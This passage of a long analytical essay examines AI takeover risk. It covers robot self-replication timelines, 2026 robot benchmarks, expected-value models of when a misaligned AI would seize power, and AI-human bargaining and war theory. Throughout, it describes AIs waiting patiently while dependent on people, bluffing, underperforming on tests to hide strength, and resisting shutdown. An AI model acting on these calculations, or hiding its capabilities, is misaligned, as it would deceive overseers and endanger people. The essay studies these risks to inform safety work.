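The other method asks how soon a robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work. At a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in

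100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

But that price assumes the factory already exists. Building new ones in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it again because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots. Its summary figure is about a year, although it gives "a few years" at the end of the same note.

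Both methods leave out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers. These would have to double too, and they take a lot of equipment and often a long time to build. Both methods also assume that today's robot bodies could do a person's work if the AI controlling them were good enough, which Lee doubts. The estimate is best taken as a guide to what might happen after robots can replace people, and it gives no date for when they will.

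If a one-year doubling time is roughly right, though, growth would be fast. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at a constant pace. Forethought expects the pace to increase, because goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, as past growth of the whole economy would suggest, the same growth would take about five and a half years.

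The last stage is much more speculative. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests tiny machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop something like this directly, perhaps from biology. Lee thinks enough smart AI systems would probably find a solution, but that this might require a new approach that takes decades to develop.

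### What robots could do in late 2026

Cotra and Lee both wanted to track what robots can do and how many humanoids are being produced. Lee especially wanted to track their cost and how easily people could repair them. There has been a lot of new evidence about robots' abilities since the debate.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept any notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart.

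In 90 attempts at housework by all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. All the models had the same body, so the gap between 61 and 43 must come from the software, as Cotra would expect. The laundry result is harder to interpret, because a better model might succeed with the same hands, or the hands might be the problem.

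The Chinese outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October test in another simulation, in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After someone added the instruction to grip the handles, it picked the pot up with both hands. The robot's hands were good enough for this task, but it lacked the common sense to use the handles. In the same test, though, all four general-purpose models did worse than a specialised robot program on jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

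General models have since improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many systems on five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every program designed only for robots. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, warns that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

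The best-known factory trial so far used specialised software. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, humanoid robots running DeepMind's models worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long it lasted.

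Sorting brackets is a narrow job, and the new model's results on other tasks are uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in DeepMind's tests, the model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The earlier model succeeded with the mug 29% of the time and never completed the other two tasks.

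Even a 96% success rate would be low for an AI with no people to help it. If replacing a motor took twenty steps and a robot got each one right 96% of the time, with no chance to retry, it would complete about 44% of its repairs (0.96²⁰). A robot that could notice and correct its mistakes would do much better. But it would also need to understand its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that models controlling a simulated robot often failed to do so. In one scenario, designed to bring out such failures, a small Claude model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

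Bhamidipaty and colleagues also collected old forecasts, which mostly support Lee's instinct. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every household by 2020. Those forecasters didn't have software that could learn a new task from five practice runs, so their mistakes are weaker evidence against Cotra than they seem. The progress of 2026 supports her view that software was holding robots back. It is much weaker evidence about repair, because a simulated elbow never wears out and a trial of unknown length doesn't show how well a real one lasts.

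### An AI that still needs its electrician

As long as AI systems need tens of millions of workers, an AI with long-term goals has a strong reason not to kill them or start a war that would wreck the grid. It has no similar reason to leave people in charge. Rulers have always depended on farmers for food, but that dependence has seldom been enough to make the farmers free. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

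Lee is more sceptical than Cotra about robots, but his forecasts also suggest that an AI could hold power before it could survive without people. He can imagine an AI running a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. If he is right that robots will take fifty years, the gap would be longer than on Cotra's forecast.

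During that period people could refuse to work, and an AI that needed them would have to take the threat seriously. But to be effective, they would have to know what they were working for and act together. AI agents already hire strangers for errands without explaining the purpose. One electrician who refuses to mend a motor achieves little if the next one accepts the job. A strike by everyone who runs the power grid would put far more pressure on the AI, though it would also cut off the strikers' own heating and water.

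Dependence on people could also make a misaligned AI patient. If companies are going to build robots and automate chip factories anyway, an AI that behaves well for ten years may be given everything it needs to do without people. We could then infer little about its goals from the absence of conflict during those years. Cotra suggests looking for attempts by AI systems to become more self-sufficient, since an AI that tried to take over today would have to do that first. This would be easier to spot if an AI were secretly buying robots than if its owners were buying them for it.

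None of this restrains an AI that misjudges how much it needs people or cares only about the next few weeks. Such an AI could do great harm and bring itself down as well. How much an AI loses by waiting also depends on its goal. An AI meant to make as many pumps as possible over a century can obey people for ten years and still have most of the century left, while one that has to meet a target by December gains nothing from robots that arrive after the deadline.

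## Which goals would make conflict worth the risk?

An AI that no longer needed its electrician would still have to beat the people who could stop it, and it might lose. Take a single AI that can either cooperate with people or try to seize control, and leave aside any bargain the two might strike. If p is its chance of success, it does better to try when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of cooperating

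Suppose cooperating guarantees the AI 1% of all resources, while conflict gives it everything if it wins and nothing if it loses. If the AI values resources in proportion to how much it has, it chooses conflict whenever its chance of winning is above 1%. If value rises only with the square root of resources, 1% is worth a tenth as much as everything (√0.01 = 0.1), so the AI chooses conflict only when its chance of winning is above 10%.

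How bad failure would be matters as much as how much the AI could gain. Suppose getting everything is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth −0.1, because the AI strongly dislikes what would follow. The proportional AI then needs a chance of success above 10% instead of 1%. But an AI that expects its developers to delete it whatever it does has almost nothing to lose, so even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes misaligned AI systems as being in roughly this position today, since people would soon modify or shut down any system that openly started making paperclips.

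### Carlsmith's conditions

This comparison applies only to certain kinds of AI. Carlsmith's original report concentrates on systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans ("agentic planning"), and understand what power over people would allow them to do ("strategic awareness"). He argues that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.

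In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith turned to the AI's own incentives and wrote that some of his earlier work had been too vague about them. In his revised account, the AI must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. It must also consider seizing power as an option. Some part of its motivation must concern outcomes in the world, far enough ahead that it would have time to gain power and use it.

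Even then, the AI would try to seize power only if it preferred its best plan for doing so to its best plan that leaves people in charge. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million.

| Carlsmith's term | What it measures | The employee's case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best peaceful option is | Her job and salary |
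| Ambition | How much the agent wants what it would win | $10 million, spent in hiding under a new name |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it must do on the way | Lying and stealing |
| Failure aversion | How much it wants to avoid a failed attempt | Getting caught |

Suppose she rates her present life at 60, life as a rich fugitive at 80 and prison at 10. Stealing the money would be worth the risk only if her chance of success were above 71%. If having lied and stolen would lower either outcome by 10 points, her chance would have to be above 86%. If it would lower them by 20 or more, even certain success would leave her no better off than she is now.

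Older arguments seldom went into this detail because they assumed an AI that could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a way to take over without doing anything it dislikes, so even a slight use for more power is reason enough to try. For example, Bostrom imagined an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

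In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) describes a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with her family. If taking over the world means a month away from home, she will probably stay and accept a slightly lower chance that the paperclip gets made. He also points out that the value of taking over depends on how the AI does it. A flourishing kingdom might be worth having, but not if the only way to take it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI that had to wreck the power grid to win would face the same problem.

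Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if capabilities rose very fast. But he adds that this AI would arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker AI systems, some of them working to contain it. Arguments that assume an easy takeover therefore don't apply to every earlier AI.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The square-root AI always benefits from having more resources. An AI that can use only 1% of all resources gets everything it wants by cooperating, so conflict isn't worth the risk, however likely it is to succeed. If an AI can use 10% and values every part of that equally, the 1% it gets by cooperating gives it a tenth of what it wants, so it chooses conflict when its chance of success is above 10%.

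Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be easily satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they contrast a person's need for oxygen, which has a limit, with her wish to improve the world, which may not. If that wish has no limit, neither do her preferences as a whole. Similarly, an AI with thousands of goals would have a use for the rest of the universe if even one of them had no limit. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more energy to check the colour and defend the car against anyone who might paint it blue.

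This is a good argument that an AI would usually have some use for more resources. It doesn't show that the AI would take much risk to get them. Suppose cooperation fully satisfies 99% of what an AI cares about, and the other 1% is a goal whose value grows in proportion to resources. With a safe 1% of resources, the AI already has

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9901

of what it could gain by winning. If failure would cost it all of that, it needs a chance of success above 99%. So it would leave people alone while they could still make failure reasonably likely, and might turn on them once they couldn't.

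Yudkowsky and Soares give another answer, which doesn't require the AI to want everything. A superintelligence content with a few solar systems would still start from Earth, and might strip the planet because that was the most direct route to its goal. This is a serious problem if the AI doesn't care about people at all, but even a slight preference for leaving them alone could change its route if the detour took little extra effort.

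Some unintended goals may also be easy for people to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying such goals for AI systems that aren't caught behaving dangerously. The leading candidate is a desire for high scores of the kind the AI received in training. Refusing to give the AI a score that takes almost no resources to provide lowers the value of cooperating and turns a cooperative situation into a hostile one for no benefit. Giving it scores would work less well if it also wanted certainty that they would never stop, for the same reason that the car painter keeps checking its car.

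### Attitude to risk

Forethought proposes training AI systems to get less and less value from additional resources, whatever they want the resources for. The difference this makes can be enormous. An AI that values resources in proportion, and has an even chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe to give up the attempt. Forethought contrasts it with an AI whose utility from w dollars is

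u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI gets nearly all the utility it can ever have from its first few hundred dollars. Its utility is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and would reach only 1 if it had the whole universe. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 has an expected utility of just over 0.5, so the AI prefers it to a 50% chance of getting the whole universe. If the AI discounts later payments at 10% a year, about ten cents a day, paid indefinitely, is worth the same $394.

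The result depends on the AI trusting people slightly more than its own plan. If it put its chance of success at 52%, no sum would be enough, since a 51% chance of unlimited money is worth at most 0.51 on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be that confident, and hopes the method would work on earlier systems.

Too much risk aversion of this sort creates a different problem. An AI that gets nearly all its utility from the first $10 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A risk-averse AI can also act in ways that no one else would consider cautious. Forethought notes that an AI that cared only about human welfare and greatly feared the worst outcomes might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a small risk of something even worse.

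Developers would also struggle to check that the training had worked. Forethought suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on gambles up to $100,000, but nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance at controlling the world. Its behaviour with small sums may make an AI look more or less risk-averse than it would be at those stakes. One AI in Forethought's examples treats a $1,000 gamble almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would, yet would give up a 50% chance of everything for a 51% chance of about $4 million.

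### Deadlines and impatience

The longer the period an AI's goal covers, the more time the AI has to benefit from winning. Suppose the factory AI could spend three years seizing control, making no pumps in that time, and then make ten times as many a year as before. If it failed, it would never make another pump.

| What the AI cares about | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| Pumps over the next three years | No chance is enough |
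| Pumps over the next four years | 40% |
| Pumps over the next five years | 25% |
| Pumps over the next ten years | 14% |
| Pumps over the next century | 10.3% |
| Pumps for ever, but each year counts half as much as the one before | 80% |

Most of the change comes in the first few years, and extending the goal from ten years to a hundred makes little difference. The bottom row shows that impatience can have much of the same effect as a deadline.

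These figures depend on how fast the AI can act. If the seizure took a month, an AI that cared only about the next year's pumps would need just an 11% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. A deadline is therefore less reassuring when the AI is more capable. But an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, one of Carlsmith's examples, would rarely have time to seize anything useful.

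Carlsmith thinks companies will want AI systems that pursue some outcomes over years, such as a firm's growth over the next five years. He sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about the whole future of the universe, a goal often assumed in older arguments. An AI could still develop such a goal by accident, for example if it was trained to be harmless and came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

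### Harm as a cost and harm as a rule

Most of these examples leave out concern for people. If the proportional AI subtracts 0.05 for the harm an attempt would do, on the scale where everything is worth 1, it needs a chance of success above 6% instead of 1%. But if it could gain ten times as many resources, and its safe share grew in proportion, the same harm would count for only 0.005, with everything again worth 1, and a chance above 1.5% would be enough. A concern for people that looks substantial in a weak AI may therefore have little effect once there is much more to gain.

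Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for the extreme case in which an AI values a goal so highly that the progress it could make outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. He thinks those who defend this idea need to explain why training would go that badly wrong. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone.

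A rule against certain actions applies however much an agent could gain by breaking it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes an agent that asks of each action whether it involves lying, and refuses if it does. It would refuse to lie today even if that meant telling five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. He would like AI systems to treat instructions in much the same way, so that an AI would obey an order to shut down even though it could then follow no further orders.

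But an AI with a strong goal has a reason to look for plans that the rule narrowly permits. A factory AI forbidden to lie to its managers could put the bad news on page 700 of a report. The more ways an AI has to get what it wants, the more likely it is that one of them breaks no rule as the AI understands it. Broadening the rule helps only up to a point, because an AI that refuses anything remotely doubtful can't do much work. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit an AI's opportunities as well as its motives, just as people teach children not to steal and also lock their doors.

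### Act now or wait

An AI whose chance of success is growing may do better to cooperate for now. Suppose it has a 20% chance today and would have a 60% chance next year. If we ignore the small value of cooperating, it should wait unless the risk of losing its opportunity in the meantime is above two thirds. If it already has a 60% chance and would gain only six percentage points by waiting, it should act now if that risk is above about 9%.

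An AI that waits could lose its chance to seize power. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change the AI's goal, or its developers might abandon it for a better model. It concludes that weaker AI systems might therefore try to seize power earlier than people would otherwise expect. The arrival of rival AI systems would add to the pressure. *If Anyone Builds It* notes more generally that a plan lasting a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one lasting a century.

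Replacement also makes cooperation less attractive. If the proportional AI has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the 1% it gets by cooperating, that share is worth only 0.1% to it, so it will accept much worse odds in a conflict. But an AI loses little by being replaced if it expects its successor to have the same goal. An early attempt would also probably fail, and it would give the people who survived a clear warning.

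### Do trained systems have lasting goals?

These calculations predict little about an AI whose goals change with every conversation. Researchers disagree about whether training will produce more lasting goals.

MIRI holds that solving long-term problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so an AI that finishes them must keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever its opponent gets in the way but always plays to win. In *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) extend this argument to AI systems that could automate large scientific projects, and argue that rewarding behaviour is a very imprecise way of choosing their goals.

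In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Soares argues that the more an AI's success depends on making and revising long plans, the more consistently it will steer towards particular results. He doesn't claim that an AI trained to achieve something must want that thing. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks more capable models are much less likely to make such mistakes.

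An essay on the website Human Progress argues that developers can give advanced AI systems limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. It uses chess programs as an example. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, because its goal covers only one game or even one move. On this view, an AI that turns to blackmail in a test is continuing the story in its prompt. The essay quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares this to a model writing romance when someone places it in a romance novel.

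Stockfish plays relentlessly to win but does nothing to avoid being unplugged, because it can plan only within the game. An AI that runs a company for five years has to plan for power cuts, lawsuits and managers who change their minds, so its plans have to account for the people who can switch it off. It might have learned to treat those people as obstacles, or as the ones who decide what it should be working on. Developers can instruct it to do the latter, but that doesn't guarantee that it has learned to.

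The essay's claim that language models respond only when someone queries them also fits chatbots better than agents such as Luna, which ran a shop for months. But Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, which a relentless planner would be unlikely to do.

In a 2025 essay on AI motivations, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He thinks an AI might pursue an outcome for years, but only because its instructions call for it, and that a copy with different instructions would pursue something else. He found that when models had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they were mostly serving goals that a reader could recognise from the prompt or the task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

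A lack of stable goals would make an AI takeover less likely, because a three-year plan fails if the AI drops it when the conversation ends. Agents that keep notes might partly get around this by leaving themselves a plan to continue in the next session. Even without stable goals, AI systems could still do harm. A model that plays a villain for an hour can do damage in that time, and the Human Progress essayist wouldn't give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

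MIRI's view would gain support if models pursued the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks, especially if they did worse at those tasks to serve it. It would gain more if the aim survived training meant to remove it, or became stronger as models got better at long projects. The opposing view would gain support if misbehaviour disappeared after small changes to a scenario, such as leaving out the dramatic emails about an imminent shutdown, or if copies of a model with different instructions did not tend to work towards a common goal.

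MIRI would find it hardest to explain a model that overcame serious obstacles in a year-long project and still let people cancel the project halfway, if nobody had yet solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. Obedience in an obvious test is much weaker evidence against MIRI's view, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would obey there too. Researchers would learn more by cancelling real projects without warning, when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

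## Would AI systems and people bargain or fight?

People and an AI could settle a dispute through compromise instead of obedience or a fight. For example, managers who want to close one production line could let the factory AI keep another running. If a fight would wreck machines on both lines, some deal of this kind should be better for both sides than fighting.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used the same reasoning to ask why wars happen. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should always be some agreement beforehand that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate how people will respond, and have roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks such systems could fight without a government of their own,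 whether as one powerful AI, a swarm of identical agents or a group of very large AI corporations, and that the result might look more like a civil war than a war between states.

### The bargaining range

Suppose AIs and people are in dispute over resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AIs have a 40% chance of winning, and each side loses 10 in the fighting whatever happens. Each side can then expect:

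AIs: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

People: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Both sides would do better with any deal that gives the AIs between 30 and 50 than by fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. If the AIs became stronger, the range would move in their favour but stay as wide. A risk-averse AI would settle for somewhat less than 30.

The model doesn't predict where in the range the two sides would settle or guarantee that people would keep what they have. If the AIs held only 10 at the start, they would gain by fighting, so people would have to give up at least another 20 to keep the peace. AI systems legally own nothing today, so everything they got in such a deal would have to come from someone else.

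### Disagreeing about who would win

Now suppose the AIs put their chance of winning at 70%, while people still put the AIs' chance at 40%. The AIs expect 60 from a fight and won't accept less. People expect 50 from a fight, so they won't concede more than 50. No deal satisfies both, even though at least one side must be wrong about the odds.

A smaller disagreement would still have left room for a deal. If the AIs had put their chance of winning at 55%, they would have demanded at least 45, and both sides could have accepted any deal that gave the AIs between 45 and 50. The more harm a fight would do to the two sides, the more they can misjudge their chances and still reach a deal.

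Goldstein expects AIs and people to misjudge each other badly. They have never fought a war, so there are no earlier battles to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons that would devastate a city could not damage a data centre. Developers measure AI systems mostly by testing them on questions or tasks, and there is no obvious way to estimate the chance of winning a war from a test score.

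All this makes the odds hard to estimate, but two equally unsure sides can still make a deal if they settle on the same estimate, such as 40%. Goldstein therefore adds reasons why their estimates would differ. AIs may analyse evidence in ways that people don't. People who think of AI as a docile tool may be certain of winning and see nothing to negotiate about. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side knows little. An AI might pretend to be strong to get better terms, or pretend to be harmless so that people are less likely to switch it off.

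*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even people who share their data can disagree about what a model can do. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. AIs and people with reasons to hide things from each other could disagree much more.

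In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton explains why the two sides may not solve this problem by showing each other what they can do. A side may be unable to prove its strength without giving away the secret behind it. For example, if an AI demonstrates a hidden way into the power grid, people will close it. Clifton suggests that two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. People might one day inspect a copy of an AI in this way, but an AI couldn't do the same with a government, because a government can't be copied.

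### When the odds are about to change

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose everyone knows that the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 40% to 90% next year. The AIs could then expect 80 from a fight, so people could keep at most 20. People can expect 50 if they fight now. The AIs might promise never to take more than 45, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once they were stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later.

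People needn't fight if the AIs can give them enough in advance. Suppose the resources are worth 100 every year, and whoever wins a war keeps them from then on. If people have a 60% chance of winning and would lose 10 from the war itself, they expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 over two years from fighting at once. The AIs could beat that by giving people the full 100 in the first year and 20 in the second, for a total of 120.

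Over eleven years, advance payment isn't enough to prevent war. Fighting at once is worth 650 to people, while peace is worth at most 210, with 100 in the first year and 110 over the next ten, when the AIs are stronger. A division of 660 for people and 440 for the AIs would be better than war for both, since the AIs expect only 430 from fighting at once, but people couldn't trust the AIs to stick to that division.

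Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. The weaker side can start the war too, because an AI that expects people to attack before it grows stronger has a reason to attack first.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AIs' power to grow. More data and computing make models better in fairly predictable ways, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. Fearon argued that rational parties may still be able to bargain through gradual change, so sudden jumps are especially dangerous. An AI could also gain power without becoming more intelligent, for example if robots became able to do electrical repairs and human electricians could no longer bargain over that work.

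Some deals would themselves shift power between AI systems and people, as ceding high ground does in a border dispute. An AI that accepts an off switch, for example, becomes weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would leave the AI somewhat stronger in the next dispute.

Unlike Sparta, which could not control how fast Athens grew, people decide whether to build more powerful AIs, so they could slow down instead of fighting. But no single person or company makes that decision, and each developer may fear that the others will carry on.

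### How fast the balance could move

People would have less time to make a trustworthy agreement if AI systems were speeding up AI research. The most direct evidence on whether they are is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

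The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

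These figures depend a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This creates another information problem, because outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

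METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from continuing to accelerate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better ones, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation could fail, because a bottleneck may not be visible until research reaches it.

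METR's figures measure performance on benchmarks, not the chance of winning a war, so we can't use them to predict when a 40% chance would become 90%. But if that change would have taken four years at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut it to two, leaving people half the time to develop inspections and agree on terms. Faster progress could also help people defend themselves against AIs that oppose them, if some of the new models reliably do what people want.

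### Limiting a war that has started

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, affects how a war would escalate more than how it would begin. In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1. If one side goes all out while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. So each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

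Human enemies sometimes reach that level of confidence without talking to each other, by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. For example, people who have to guess the same number as a stranger tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Such limits work best when both sides have something to lose if either crosses them. An army may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

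AIs may have no cities or civilians, so if they spared human ones, people would have nothing similar to spare in return. AI data centres may also stand inside human cities, where an attack on the machines would kill people who live nearby. These obstacles to mutual restraint are strong for civilians but weaker for some other targets. As long as AIs and people draw power from the same grid, for example, both would benefit from leaving it alone. AIs trained on human writing also know that a shoreline can serve as a limit on fighting.

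Goldstein proposes remedies for each of his three causes, though all of them face difficulties.

| Cause of war | Goldstein's remedies | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the odds | Better tests, research into how AI systems work inside, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence as people do | An AI may do badly on purpose in a test that would reveal its strength |
| Shifts in power | Limits on how fast capabilities grow and on AIs improving other AIs | Each developer gains by exceeding the limit while the others obey it |
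| Missing focal points | Separate civilian and military AIs, a territory for AIs such as Antarctica, and published lists that match each human city to a computing cluster | A territory could also give AIs a base from which to grow stronger |

He also suggests giving AIs a place in democratic institutions, because democracies almost never fight each other, and building AIs with many different designs, so that it is harder for them to unite. Using many designs may conflict with making AIs more like people, since AIs that all resemble people will also resemble one another.

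### When the AIs are very good at keeping promises

Clifton focuses on conflict between AIs, which could do great harm even to people who took no part in it. He asks why very capable AIs would ever fight, given that they might be able to solve commitment problems that people can't. For instance, two AIs could build a new AI together whose only goal is to carry out their treaty.

Early AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they know how to make their promises credible, and an AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals. An AI that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Suppose two AIs each commit, before learning what the other has done, to fight unless they get 60 percent of what they are dividing. They can't both get that much, so if both keep their word, they fight a war that neither wanted. Clifton suggests that AIs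 could reduce this risk by committing in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands are incompatible.

Whether the two sides can reach a deal also depends on what the AIs want. In the original example, the bargaining range was 30 to 50. If each side counts half of whatever the other gets as a loss to itself, the range shrinks to between about 37 and 43. If each side counts all of it as a loss, only a single deal is as good as fighting, and none is better. Clifton warns that developers could accidentally produce such spite by training AIs in settings that reward doing better than an opponent instead of doing well.

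### Would legal rights make AIs safer?

Clifton looks for solutions in the design of AIs, but the law also affects what an AI can gain from peace. Under current law an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this gives a misaligned AI little reason to behave. The AI already expects to lose everything if people get their way, so threatening further punishment can't deter it.

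In one model, AI systems and people are the two sides in a game. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to permanently disempower the other, or it can ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for people. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

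Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Companies would still make the AIs work for them, but an AI that obeyed might get a payoff of 1,500 and leave people with 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than in a mutual attack, and people would have no reason to change anything. But this peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people couldn't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still have the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. People could also take the right away later, and the AIs would expect them to, since honouring it leaves people worse off.

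Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could enforce an exchange of computing time for a new vaccine, but not a contract in which the two sides agree not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines would deter them.

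Trade seems to reduce violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

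### How much trade would be enough?

Trade makes peace possible in this game but not certain. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

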